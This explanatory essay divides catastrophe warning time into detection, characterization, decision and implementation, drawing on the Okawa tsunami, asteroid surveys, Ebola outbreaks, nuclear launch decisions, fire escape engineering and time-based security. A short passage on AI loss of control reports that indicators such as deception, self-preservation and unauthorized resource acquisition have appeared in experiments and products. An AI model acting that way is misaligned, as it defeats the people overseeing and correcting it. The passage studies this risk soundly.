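# Dividing catastrophe warning time into detection, characterization, decision and implementation

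## Warning time and the four phases it is divided into

Warning time is the interval in which people can still avert or soften a coming catastrophe. In that time, people have to notice the threat and find out how serious it is, someone with authority has to choose a response, and people have to carry it out. Astronomers estimate warning time for asteroids on course to hit the Earth, health officials for epidemics, and military staffs for missile attacks. They commonly quote it as a single figure, which doesn't show how long each step takes.

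The earthquake that caused the tsunami in northeastern Japan on March 11, 2011 struck at 14:46. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), the agency issued its first tsunami warning at 14:49 and forecast a height of six meters for Miyagi Prefecture. The forecast was far too low because the agency's quick method of estimating magnitude gave 7.9, which it later revised to 9.0. At about 15:10 a buoy 10 kilometers offshore recorded a rapid rise in sea level, and at 15:14 the agency raised the Miyagi forecast to over ten meters. At Okawa Elementary School, in the Miyagi city of Ishinomaki, pupils and teachers stayed in the school grounds for about 50 minutes. City trucks with loudspeakers told residents to evacuate at around 15:30. The group finally set off for higher ground near the river, and the tsunami arrived at 15:37. Seventy-four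 children and ten teachers died or went missing, according to the summary of the court rulings in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Compensation finalized for families of pupils killed in tsunami*. The Japan Times (2017) reported that climbing the hill above the school would have saved them all.

The school had 51 minutes of warning counting from the earthquake, 48 from the first official alert, 23 from the corrected forecast and about seven from the loudspeaker trucks. All four figures are correct, but they don't explain why the children were still in the yard. Yoshioka, Saito and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from the Okawa Elementary School Tsunami Litigation?*, trace the delay to the school's manuals. None of the manuals clearly named a place to go in a tsunami, so the teachers did not know where to take the children, even though the radio was broadcasting the warning and some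 people told them to go to the hill. Yoshioka and Saito were the bereaved families' lawyers, so they were not neutral, but the Sendai High Court agreed with them on this point. It found that the school should have revised its manual by April 2010 and designated a route and a destination.

### The endpoints and the phases

Warning time starts when someone could first notice the threat, whether or not anyone does. It ends at the deadline, the last moment when a given response can begin and still work. The deadline usually comes before the harm. If a school needs ten minutes to climb a hill, its deadline is ten minutes before the tsunami arrives.

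Four phases have to fit between those two points.

| Phase | Starts when | Ends when | At Okawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | someone could first notice the threat | someone able to raise an alarm recognizes a possible threat | 14:46 to 14:49 at the latest |
| Characterization | someone has recognized a possible threat | observers have confirmed or dismissed it, and know its size, timing and nature well enough to choose a response | to 14:49 or 15:14, depending on how much the teachers needed to know |
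| Decision | enough is known to choose | someone with authority commits to a response | until shortly before 15:37 |
| Implementation | someone has committed to a response | the response is in place and working | still under way when the wave came |

The uncertain entry for characterization affects how much of the warning time is counted as decision. The first trial revealed that the principal had once said the school would not withstand a five-meter tsunami, and the first forecast was for six meters. For moving the children uphill, characterization was arguably complete three minutes after the earthquake, and the decision took up nearly all the remaining time. For people who trusted a seawall, however, the difference between six meters and over ten could determine whether they left. The Japan Meteorological Agency accepts that its low first forecasts may have led some of them to delay leaving.

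Specialists often use different endpoints. Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, count warning time from an asteroid's discovery to its impact. *Efficiency of a wide-area survey in achieving short- and long-term warning* (2011) uses a similar measure, "lead time," which runs from the first determination of the orbit to the impact. Both measures start after detection, so they don't count the years when nobody spotted the object as lost time. Both also run to the impact, when most responses are no longer useful. The wider definition is difficult to apply because "could notice" depends on which instruments are assumed, and a better telescope makes the starting point earlier.

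### Four hazards

Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid well enough, they can project its path far ahead, so warning of a large impact can run to years or decades. Small asteroids are too faint to see until they are close, yet the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 20 meters across and released the energy of roughly 500 kilotons of TNT. Cheng and colleagues simulated how well the ten-year sky survey of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory would detect 17,424 impactors. Among those detected, the median warning was 12.4 days for objects of 10 to 20 meters, 21.5 days for 20 to 50 meters and 106.2 days for 50 to 140 meters. These figures probably understate the warning that decades of accumulated observations would give, because every simulated impact falls within the survey's ten years. An asteroid approaching from the direction of the Sun can stay hidden until it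 hits, so the telescope proposal *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope Mission White Paper IV. Key Scientific Mission* (2026) does not guarantee a minimum warning time.

A pandemic is an epidemic that has spread across many countries. The speed of transmission determines how long officials have to act. Each infected person can infect others, so the number of people to trace, test and treat grows while officials deliberate, and a measure that would have stopped a cluster of twenty cases may do little against two thousand. Because there is no date of impact, the deadline for a measure is the point at which the outbreak becomes too large for it to work, and officials may recognize that point only afterward. The time available to contain an outbreak near its source is days to weeks, and the 7-1-7 Alliance's *FAQ* (2023) cites a median of eight days just to detect one.

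A salvo of ballistic missiles leaves less time than any other form of nuclear attack. Flight time sets the limit, at about half an hour for a missile fired from one continent at another and less for one fired from a submarine near the target's coast. The United States uses infrared satellites and ground radars to watch for launches, and analysts look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor before they treat a signal as a real attack. A president could then order a launch under attack, which means firing the country's own missiles after its sensors have detected the enemy launch and before the enemy warheads land. Other nuclear decisions allow more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes windows of a few minutes from windows of hours or a few days. The longer windows might follow, for example, the use of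 a nuclear weapon in a regional war.

The danger from artificial intelligence that most resembles these three is loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorized limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Nobody knows how long the warning would be, because no orbit, incubation period or flight time determines it. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually and proposes watching for seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behavior and the unauthorized acquisition of resources. Its scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research settings. The institute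 reports that all seven have already appeared across experiments, academic research and products in use, so the current level is above 1. If those are the right indicators, the threat is already detectable, but nobody knows the deadline for stopping it.

### Where the division comes from

The four phases combine the different ways that public health, nuclear planning and research on disaster warnings divide up warning time. Each scheme is detailed in places where the others are coarse.

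Public health has the most explicit milestones. Under the target known as 7-1-7, a health system should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. The 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target, has had to define each date. In one of its examples, a country investigates malaria when a district reports 50 suspected cases in a week. Surveillance detects an outbreak on May 2, but clinic records later show that cases had already passed 50 in the week ending April 23, so April 23 becomes the date of emergence. In another example, a database contains figures above the alert threshold on February 4, but the analyst doesn't notice them until February 6. The Alliance dates detection to February 4 and counts the two days as a delay in notification.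 The definition in the table above requires a person to recognize the threat, so under it the two days belong to detection. The total time is the same either way, but the definition affects which step a reviewer would identify as slow.

The 7-1-7 framework has no separate interval for laboratory work, but *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* distinguishes detection, the first identification of a possible threat, from confirmation, which establishes by laboratory test or other diagnosis that the disease is present. Johnstone and Lence, in *Assessing the Life Safety Performance of Integrated Emergency Action Plans*, describe a similar split in American dam safety, where a federal method estimates separate times for detection, verification and notification after a sudden dam failure. Neither scheme includes a separate interval for deciding how to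 respond.

In 2018, Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the US government, carried it out. In the resulting report, Chambers and colleagues divide the process of deciding whether to use nuclear weapons into situation assessment, the development and evaluation of courses of action, and direction of the force, which means transmitting the president's orders. Situation assessment covers both detection and characterization. The middle phase is the decision, which includes drawing up the options as well as choosing among them. Chambers and colleagues expect advisers to go back and forth between assessing the situation and revising the options, rather than moving straight from alarm to launch as is usually pictured, and they treat an order to use nuclear weapons as only one possible result.

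Research on early warning covers the end of the process, when thousands of people have to act on an official's decision. Siam, Lindell and Wang (2024), in *Modeling of multi-hazard warning dissemination time distributions*, describe two chains of events, one for the hazard and one for the community's response. For a distant tsunami, a national center detects the first signs and projects which coasts are exposed, local emergency managers choose what to recommend, and residents receive the warning, get ready and leave. In their simulation of a fast-moving hazard, official channels needed 180 minutes to reach 92% of the people at risk, more than three times as long as Okawa had. Word of mouth reached 90% in 13 minutes. When a tsunami starts close to shore, there may be no time for the official chain, and residents have to treat the shaking as the warning.

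Mileti and Sorensen (2015), in *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, divide the same period into the delay before officials issue a warning, the time the warning takes to spread, and the time people take to start protecting themselves after receiving it. The last interval is never zero, because people usually react first with disbelief and check with others before they move. Warnings can also fail before they reach the public. During the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*, scientists at the Pacific warning center in Hawaii knew of the danger and tried to raise the alarm, but had hardly any contacts in the countries across the ocean from the earthquake.

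### Each response has its own time budget

In 2021 an international planetary defense conference ran an exercise around an invented asteroid, 2021 PDC, which astronomers "discovered" on April 19 and which was due to hit on October 20 of the same year. NASA's *2021 PDC Exercise Fact Sheet* (2021) gives the final estimate of its size as about 105 meters and lists "None contemplated" under space missions. Lindley Johnson, then NASA's planetary defense officer, told Inverse that six months made it "pretty much impossible" to deflect the object, that is, to nudge it off its path while keeping it whole. Even having a spacecraft ready on the launch pad would help little. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by one centimeter per second moves it about 160 kilometers in six months, ignoring the finer effects of its orbit, and the Earth is more than 12,000 kilometers wide.

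For evacuation, *Efficiency of a wide-area survey in achieving short- and long-term warning* sets a minimum lead time of 30 days for objects slightly larger than 2021 PDC, and about a week for one the size of the object that flattened the forest at Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908. Six months is several times either figure, but the margin depends on how large an area a government is willing to evacuate. Six days before the impact, the predicted strike zone had narrowed to 23 kilometers across, near the point where Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic meet, but in the worst case serious damage would still have covered a region 300 kilometers wide. A government that waited for that prediction before evacuating would have had only six days left.

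The same asteroid, found on the same day, left time to spare for one response and far too little for another. Slack is the warning time minus the time the four phases need. Planners have to work it out separately for each response, along with the binding phase, which is the phase whose shortening would most readily make a late response timely. A more sensitive survey in 2014 would almost certainly have caught 2021 PDC on an earlier pass, and seven years would have allowed time for a deflection attempt and for a reconnaissance mission to measure the asteroid. Options also expire one at a time. NASA's report on another asteroid exercise found that discussions of what to do took too little account of the go/no-go dates for space missions, and it called for planners to work out when they must decide in order to keep later options open.

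The same holds for a flood in a single valley. Mileti and Sorensen advise emergency managers to match the instruction to the time left before the water arrives. People with hours can drive away, while people with minutes may have to leave on foot. In the nuclear case, the deadline can change even if the attack does not. A president who fears losing the land-based missiles or the means of giving orders must act before the enemy warheads land, whereas retaliation from submarines at sea can wait. Chambers and colleagues therefore list forces and command links that could survive a first strike among the ways to relieve the pressure on the president.

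## How the phases add up, and what makes one of them binding

When the four phases follow one another, their lengths add up, and a response succeeds if

detection + characterization + decision + implementation ≤ warning time.

Slack is the right-hand side minus the left, so a response with a slack of minus ten days is ten days late.

Planners have to count implementation time only once. A school with a ten-minute climb to safety can end its warning time at the last moment for leaving and exclude the climb from the sum, or end it when the wave arrives and count the climb as implementation. Using the earlier deadline and also counting the climb would subtract the same ten minutes twice. All the sums below include implementation, so their deadline is the moment by which the response has to be working.

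### The same sum in fire safety and computer security

For more than forty years, fire engineers have compared the time people have to escape with the time they need. They now call these the available and required safe escape times. Cooper (1981), in *Estimating Safe Available Egress Time From Fires*, described a room as safe if the people in it could get out before smoke or heat made it hazardous. The Australian building code, ABCB's *NCC 2019 Volume One* (2019), required designers to show that the available time exceeded the time needed. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) applied the same test to every fire scenario studied for a proposed particle accelerator near Geneva.

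Cooper measured available and required time from the moment a detector raised the alarm, while later engineers usually measure both from ignition. Suppose a detector goes off two minutes after a fire starts, people then need five minutes to get out, and the room becomes deadly ten minutes after ignition. Cooper would count eight minutes available and five required, and a modern engineer would count ten and seven. The margin is three minutes either way, but only the modern method counts detection as a phase that someone could shorten.

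The international standards body sets out the modern version in ISO's *Fire-safety engineering* (2009):

required escape time = detection + warning + pre-travel activity + travel.

"Warning" here means only the time between detecting the fire and sounding a general alarm. It is close to zero if a sensor triggers the alarm directly, but it can be many minutes if staff have to raise it. Pre-travel activity is everything people do between hearing the alarm and first moving toward an exit. They have to recognize that the emergency is real, and then they may get dressed, collect their belongings or wake their children. The European guideline *CFPA E Guideline No 19* (2023) also lists detection, alarm and pre-movement times separately.

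According to ISO, pre-travel activity is often the longest part of an escape. Purser (2003) complained in *ASET And RSET* that engineers nevertheless put most of their effort into travel time. Engineers understand walking speeds and crowd flow through doors fairly well, but they know much less about the minutes before anyone moves. The same could easily happen with other hazards, since an engineer can estimate the time needed to build a spacecraft more confidently than the time a cabinet will take to approve it.

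The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed judging a computer system by whether its protection can hold off an intruder for longer than its owner needs to detect the attack and react to it (P > D + R). The legal-technology magazine Peer to Peer (2025) still teaches this rule, with the example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who take another five to respond. The bank needs a vault that can hold out for more than seven minutes.

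Schwartau also considers the case where protection causes no delay. A jeweler's window breaks at the first blow of a hammer, and sensors detect the break within a second. Calling the police, checking the call and dispatching a car take 20 seconds each, and the car takes one to four minutes to arrive. Robbers who give themselves two minutes are therefore assuming the fastest possible reaction. Schwartau calls detection plus reaction the store's exposure, which is 121 seconds if the car arrives in one minute, and the owner needs to know how much a thief can carry off in that time. For a computer network, he allows ten seconds for detection, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to reach a keyboard and two minutes to fix the problem. The exposure is nine minutes and ten seconds, and a detector twice as fast would reduce it by only five seconds.

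Both fields' terms map loosely onto the four phases.

| Phase | Escape from a fire | Time-based security |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From ignition until a sensor or a person notices the fire | Detection |
| Characterization | Checking the alarm and recognizing that the fire is real | Analyzing the alarm (part of reaction) |
| Decision | Choosing to leave | Choosing what to do (part of reaction) |
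| Implementation | Getting ready and traveling to safety | Reaching the problem and stopping the attack (part of reaction) |
| Warning time | Available safe escape time | Protection time |

Pre-travel activity covers characterization, decision and the beginning of implementation. ISO's finding that it is often the longest part therefore doesn't show whether people are slow to believe the alarm, choose what to do or get ready to leave. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* divides the period before evacuation more finely, with one phase for seeking information and another for first protective actions, and ends it with the decision to leave.

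Fire engineers contribute a detailed account of human delay and the practice of requiring a safety margin. Schwartau's model has two features that the fire equation lacks. First, the defender can add time, for example by fitting stronger glass, as well as use the existing time better. Second, the loss depends on how late the response is, since a thief who gets two minutes takes less than one who gets ten. This is also true of many catastrophes. A flood evacuation that finishes an hour late may still have saved most of the town.

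Detection alone can use up all the available time. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real values of Schwartau's three quantities in a database of publicly disclosed breaches up to 2016. Among 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software, only 150 had an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days, and victims discovered about a third of the attacks within 60 days. Only five records included an exact time until the first data left the victim's system, and four of those also had an exact discovery time. In all four, the data left before the victim discovered the attack, by margins from three days to about ten months. Four cases are few, and a database of disclosed breaches probably leaves out many attacks that defenders stopped early. But in those four, even an immediate reaction to the discovery could only have limited the theft, and preventing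 it would have required finding the intruder sooner.

### Three meanings of "binding"

When the phases add up to more than the time available, more than one of them could usually be shortened to make up the difference. In an invented example, a threat leaves 100 days, but detection takes 30 days, characterization 20, decision 25 and implementation 40. The total is 115 days, so the response comes 15 days late (a slack of minus 15).

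Implementation is the longest phase, and cutting it from 40 days to 25 would bring the total down to 100. Cutting detection to 15 days, characterization to 5 or decision to 10 would have the same effect. A phase's length matters only because it limits how much time can be saved there. Eliminating a ten-day phase, for example, would not by itself make up a 15-day shortfall.

People who call a phase the bottleneck can mean at least three things. They may mean the longest phase, which in the example is implementation. They may mean the phase that overran its plan. If the plan allowed 30, 5, 25 and 40 days, which would have met the deadline exactly, that phase is characterization, which overran by 15 days. Or they may mean the phase that is cheapest to shorten. That would be the decision phase if officials could decide in 10 days instead of 25 by agreeing in advance on the conditions for acting,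 and every other way of saving 15 days would cost far more.

From here on, "binding phase" means the phase that costs the least to shorten by enough to meet the deadline. It may not be the longest phase, which may be impossible to shorten, or the phase that overran, which depends on how the plan divided the time. If the plan for the same threat had allowed 20 days for characterization and 25 for implementation, the same events would have made implementation the phase that overran. Comparing results with a plan is a sensible way to check whether people did what they promised, but it can direct the next round of spending to the wrong phase.

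Shortening a phase has drawbacks besides the expense. ISO notes that emptying a large building for a minor fire is disruptive, and managers of many such buildings evacuate in stages, starting with the threatened parts. A manager who sounded the general alarm at the first trace of smoke would save time in serious fires but would also send everyone outside when someone had only burnt toast. Cutting characterization short has the same drawback for any hazard, because officials then act on more false alarms. Agreeing on a response in advance can save time with fewer drawbacks. Schwartau recommends that a company authorize its network administrator to take a specific action under a given condition and call the managers afterward. He says he has seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

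Which phase is binding also depends on when someone asks. Before the invented threat appears, planners can work on any of the four phases. By day 75 the first three are over, and the only way to meet the deadline is to complete 40 days' work in 25, however expensive that is. An official in charge on day 75 would reasonably call implementation the bottleneck, and an inquiry a year later could reasonably recommend faster decisions.

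Sometimes no single phase is binding. If the first five days are easy to save in each phase but the next ten are extremely hard, the best way to save fifteen days is to take five from each of three phases. If the slack is already positive, shortening a phase only adds a margin against bad luck.

### When nobody knows how long a phase will take

That margin can be worth paying for, because planners rarely know the length of a phase in advance. Suppose the average lengths of the four phases add up to 90 days, against a warning time of 100. Suppose also that their standard deviations, which measure how far a phase typically strays from its average, are 10, 10, 15 and 15 days. If the phases vary independently, the squares of the standard deviations add:

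10² + 10² + 15² + 15² = 650.

The total has a standard deviation of about 25.5 days, the square root of 650. If the total also roughly follows a normal distribution, the ten days of average slack amount to 0.39 standard deviations, which gives the plan about a 65% chance of finishing within 100 days and about a one-in-three chance of running over.

| Change to the plan | Average total (days) | Standard deviation of the total (days) | Chance of finishing within 100 days |
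|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 25.5 | 65% |
| Take 10 days off the average of any phase | 80 | 25.5 | 78% |
| Halve the spread of one phase that has a standard deviation of 15 days | 90 | 21.9 | 68% |
| Halve the spread of all four phases | 90 | 12.7 | 78% |

Making one phase more predictable helps little here, because the other three still vary. Planners would have to halve the spread of all four to gain as much as they would by saving ten days in one. When a plan is late on average, greater predictability makes success less likely, because the plan succeeds only when something goes unusually well. If the averages added up to 115 days, as in the earlier example, the chance of meeting the deadline would be about 28%, and halving the spread of one of the more variable phases would lower it to 25%.

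For a 95% chance of success, the averages would have to add up to no more than about 58 days. Even that limit assumes the warning time is known. If the warning time had a standard deviation of 20 days around its average of 100, the original 65% chance of success would fall to about 62%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a staff shortage, for example, could delay several phases at once.

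Fire engineers face the same problem and commonly multiply the required time by a safety factor, with recommended values from 1 to 4. *Analysis and optimization of fire evacuation safety performance in large urban complexes* multiplies only the movement time, by 1.2, and adds a separate margin at the end. In *Safety factors*, Hopkin, Hopkin and Spearpoint (2021) tested how much such choices matter by modeling a fire in a 50-meter-long office with sprinklers. With typical values for every input, people had 36.4 minutes before smoke made the office unsafe. The researchers then ran the model 8,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, and 84% of the runs gave less time. Cautious inputs gave 9.9 minutes, and only 9% of the runs gave less than that.

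Typical inputs produced a result far better than the typical fire, probably partly because the sprinklers always suppressed the fire in the typical case, whereas the probability of suppression in the random runs was 69%. Someone who plans for a catastrophe by writing down the most likely length of each phase can make the same mistake, because a problem somewhere in the sequence may be likely even when each phase on its own will most likely go well. Adding caution at every step can also go too far. When Hopkin and colleagues applied a safety factor above 1.5 to an already cautious result, they got an available time shorter than any in their simulations, and a designer would have spent money guarding against a fire that the model never produced.

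In *Improving Smoke Alarm Performance*, Cleary (2014) replaced the pass-or-fail answer with the percentage of people who would escape. He calculated this for each possible alarm time along 13 different routes, using measurements from 18 test fires in a mock-up of a small apartment. Half of his ordinary occupants started moving within 35 seconds of the alarm, and about 84% within 56 seconds. For elderly and less mobile people, these times were 55 and 88 seconds. An alarm that is early enough for the average person therefore comes too late for many others. Cleary judged that saving everyone might be too demanding a standard for a smoke alarm, and compared success rates of 95%, 85% and 75%.

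The alarm may also fail to go off. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method for estimating whether guards could stop an intruder in time, simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives the example of a saboteur who climbs the fence of a nuclear site, crosses open ground and breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. The guards need four minutes on average to respond, and an alarm has a 90% chance of reaching them.

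| Sensor | Chance of detecting the saboteur | Average time left when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on the open ground | 30% | 7.6 minutes |
| First door | 97% | 3.6 minutes |
| Second door | 97% | 0.1 minutes |

The guards stop the saboteur only 35% of the time. The camera gives them plenty of time but usually misses the saboteur. The door sensors almost never miss, but the first leaves slightly less time than the guards need, and the second leaves six seconds. If the camera's detection rate rose to 80%, the guards' chance of success would be 75%. If they instead halved their response time to two minutes, it would be 91%, because an alarm from the first door would then be early enough. A stronger fence would not help, because the saboteur passes it before reaching any sensor, and extra delay is useful only after there has been a chance of detection.

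### When a saved day is worth more or less than a day

Days saved no longer count equally when a response can begin only at certain times. Suppose the response to the invented threat is a rocket that can lift off only on day 70 or day 100. The phases add up to 115 days, so the rocket misses both dates. Saving 14 days would have it ready on day 101, which is still too late. Saving 15 days would let it launch on day 100, and saving 25 would have it ready ten days early. Those ten days would be worthless if the schedule were certain. If the phases varied as in the probabilistic example, aiming for day 90 instead of day 100 would raise the chance of making that launch date from 50% to 65%.

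Office hours can have the same effect. Early on Monday, February 17, 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva, where it landed at 6:02 a.m. Farhang and Grossklags recount that the Swiss Air Force could not escort the plane because it operated only on weekdays, starting at 8 a.m. The hijacker had cut detection time to almost nothing by announcing himself, but the air force would still have been closed if the alarm had come hours earlier. Schwartau mentions security staff who took as long as 64 hours to learn of an attack, which is also the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

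Cleary's results contain a similar step. In some of the smoldering bedroom fires, the share of people escaping stayed at about 31% over a long range of alarm times, so an earlier alarm within that range would not have saved anyone else. Four of the 13 routes avoided both the bedroom and the hallway beside it, and people on those routes could still get out long after the others could not.

Saving a day before implementation can also bring the finish forward by more than a day, because some responses have to be stronger the later they start. In the invented example, implementation begins on day 75 and takes 40 days, so it finishes on day 115. Suppose it would take half a day less for each day sooner it began. If officials saved ten days in detection, characterization or decision, implementation would begin on day 65, take 35 days and finish on day 100, which is 15 days sooner. Planners should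 therefore be willing to pay 50% more for a day saved in those phases than for a day saved in implementation. A phase that looked slightly too expensive to shorten could then turn out to be the binding one.

Smoke slows people escaping a fire, so a delay in leaving can make the escape itself take longer. In Cleary's model, people walk at 1.05 meters per second in clear air and about 85% slower in moderately dense smoke, so a corridor that takes ten seconds to cross at first takes more than a minute later on. A growing outbreak also slows the teams tracing its cases. An asteroid mission may have to wait for a launch window, and the later the spacecraft arrives, the harder it has to push the asteroid.

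## Detecting the threat

A threat can exist for years before anyone raises an alarm. Eventually it leaves a trace that an instrument or observer could pick up, such as a faint dot in the sky or a patient with an unexplained fever. A camera, clinic or computer may then record the trace. Detection ends when someone recognizes the trace as a possible threat.

| Hazard | Threat exists | Trace | Record | Recognition |
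|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | An object is on a collision course | It reflects enough sunlight, or gives off enough heat, for a telescope to pick up | A camera photographs that part of the sky | An astronomer works out that the dot is moving and might hit the Earth |
| Outbreak | A virus infects the first person | The person falls ill or sheds virus into the sewage | A clinic notes the symptoms or a laboratory takes a sample | A health worker suspects an outbreak |
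| Missile attack | An enemy fires | The rocket exhaust gives off heat | A satellite registers the heat | An officer on duty suspects an attack |
| AI system | The system starts acting outside its limits | Its actions appear in its output or in network traffic | A log stores them | Someone reads the log and sees a problem |

Warning time starts when a threat leaves its first detectable trace, because nobody could notice it earlier. The detection phase runs from that trace until someone recognizes the threat. Photographing more of the sky or testing more patients shortens this phase by recording the trace sooner, but only if someone examines the results. More analysts or better software shorten it by reducing the time between recording the trace and understanding it.

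Detecting a threat is different from forecasting that threats of its kind will occur. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 11,343 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters and had yet to find an estimated 14,000 more. Astronomers can project the orbits of the asteroids they have found and check for collisions, but they can't do this for the others, which are known only from a statistical estimate. That estimate is a good reason to build another telescope, but a government can't use it to decide which city to evacuate. Similarly, a virologist who predicts another Ebola outbreak within ten years has not detected one, although a hospital may respond to the prediction by training its staff to recognize the disease.

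### Asteroids and comets

NASA's figures imply that astronomers have found about 45% of the asteroids larger than 140 meters. In February 2026, Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, put the share at about 40% of roughly 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026). *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) gives about 38%, based on a model of what past and current surveys should have found. The search for asteroids larger than a kilometer is much more complete, with 873 found and about 50 still missing.

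The share of 140-meter objects found so far is uncertain partly because nobody knows the total. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) extrapolated from 428 asteroids that an infrared space telescope had detected to estimate that about 13,200 near-Earth asteroids were larger than 140 meters. If that were right, the 11,343 found by December 2025 would be 86% of them.

The number found is uncertain too, because most surveys measure brightness rather than size. An asteroid's brightness depends on both its size and how reflective it is, so an object 280 meters across that reflects 5% of sunlight looks as bright as one 140 meters across that reflects 20%. Astronomers have usually used a single brightness cutoff to represent a diameter of 140 meters. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023) shows that this cutoff is unreliable, because many asteroids larger than 140 meters are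 fainter than it.

Some asteroids are hard to find because they are small or dark. Ground-based telescopes search at night, so they also can't find asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013 came from that direction, and no survey recorded its approach. People first noticed it when they saw the flash. The shock wave took more than a minute to reach the city, and flying glass injured many people who had gone to their windows to look, not realizing that a blast would follow.

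Astronomers may still have years of warning of a large asteroid approaching from the Sun's direction if they cataloged it on an earlier orbit. An object the size of the Chelyabinsk asteroid is usually too faint to have been cataloged this way. Astronomers discover other asteroids only after they have passed the Earth, as happened with 2024 YR4 in December 2024. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted four small asteroids discovered before they hit the Earth in 2024 and none in 2025. The agency attributes the difference to chance rather than to fewer impacts or worse telescopes. Two of the three closest near misses ever detected occurred in 2025, both within 500 kilometers of the Earth's surface.

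Astronomers can discover a comet from the outer solar system only a short time before it arrives, even if it is large. Many of these comets take thousands of years or more to orbit the Sun and are too faint to detect for nearly all of that time, so astronomers could not have cataloged them on an earlier pass. Astronomers discovered the comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and it passed Mars at a distance of about 140,000 kilometers in October 2014, less than 22 months later. If it had been heading for the Earth, governments would have had to assess it, choose a response, build a spacecraft and reach the comet in that time. Completing the catalog of near-Earth asteroids would not increase the warning time for such a comet.

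Two new telescopes should find many of the missing asteroids. One is at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which officially began its ten-year survey on June 30, 2026 (Rubin Observatory, 2026). It will photograph the whole southern sky every few nights. According to the NSF, the American science agency that helps fund it, the telescope takes about a thousand images a night and generates up to seven million alerts about changes in the sky. Automated systems sort the alerts because there are too many for people to read. In six weeks of early observations, the observatory found more than 11,000 new asteroids, of which 33 were near-Earth objects.

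NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, will detect asteroids by their heat rather than by reflected sunlight, which will make dark ones easier to find. It will also search parts of the sky too close to the Sun for ground-based telescopes. JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) reported in May that engineers were assembling and testing it for a launch no earlier than September 2027. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade was ready.

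Forecasts for the two telescopes can't be added, because different surveys find many of the same objects. *Modeling the Performance of the LSST in Surveying the Near-Earth Object Population* (2016) estimated that Rubin alone would find 63% of asteroids larger than 140 meters in ten years. Adding those that other surveys would already have found raised the total only to 67%. Grav expects NEO Surveyor to detect more than two-thirds in five years, including about 77% of those already known. The known asteroids it misses would add about nine percentage points, for a total of 76%. If there are about 25,000 such asteroids, some 6,000 would remain undiscovered. The National Academies' *Planetary Defense* (2023) projects that NEO Surveyor will pass 90% after 10 to 12 years, which now means the late 2030s at the earliest.

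### Outbreaks

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people, began in December 2013, when the virus infected a small child in a village in Guinea. Local health workers reported a cluster of deaths in January, but the officials who investigated them suspected cholera. Laboratories identified Ebola in March 2014, about three months after the first case, and by then the virus had spread well beyond the village.

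Under the strict definition, detection ended in January, because officials knew by then that something was killing people. The remaining two months were characterization. A reviewer who counts all three months as detection might recommend more village health workers, but Guinea's problem was the lack of a quick test for a disease that nobody there expected.

Uganda's 2022 outbreak went unrecognized for longer than Guinea's first cluster. Lamorde (2023), in *Introduction to 7-1-7*, dates its emergence to August 5 and its detection to September 17. He gives the delay as 46 days, but the dates are 43 days apart. People were dying in the community throughout that time. Lamorde attributes the delay to community surveillance, which was worn out by the Covid-19 pandemic and missed the unusual cluster of deaths, and to private clinics, whose staff did not know which symptoms should make them suspect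 a reportable disease. Staff monitoring patients with sudden fevers at the regional hospital in Mubende eventually suspected a viral hemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola, and notified the district the same day.

According to Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread*, detection took ten days when Ebola reappeared in Uganda in 2025, and the response began within one more day. Between outbreaks, Ugandan officials had used the 7-1-7 reviews to find weak points in training, laboratory testing and private clinics, and worked to correct them. Lamorde's 2022 list of remedies had included training more private providers across the country.

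That probably helped, but two outbreaks are too few to show how much, and their circumstances differed. The first known patient in 2025 was a nurse at the main referral hospital in the capital, whose illness was more likely to attract a specialist's attention than deaths in a rural district. A fairer test would compare many outbreaks before and after the training. Amanda McClelland, who wrote the Global Health NOW article, works for Resolve to Save Lives, which developed the 7-1-7 target.

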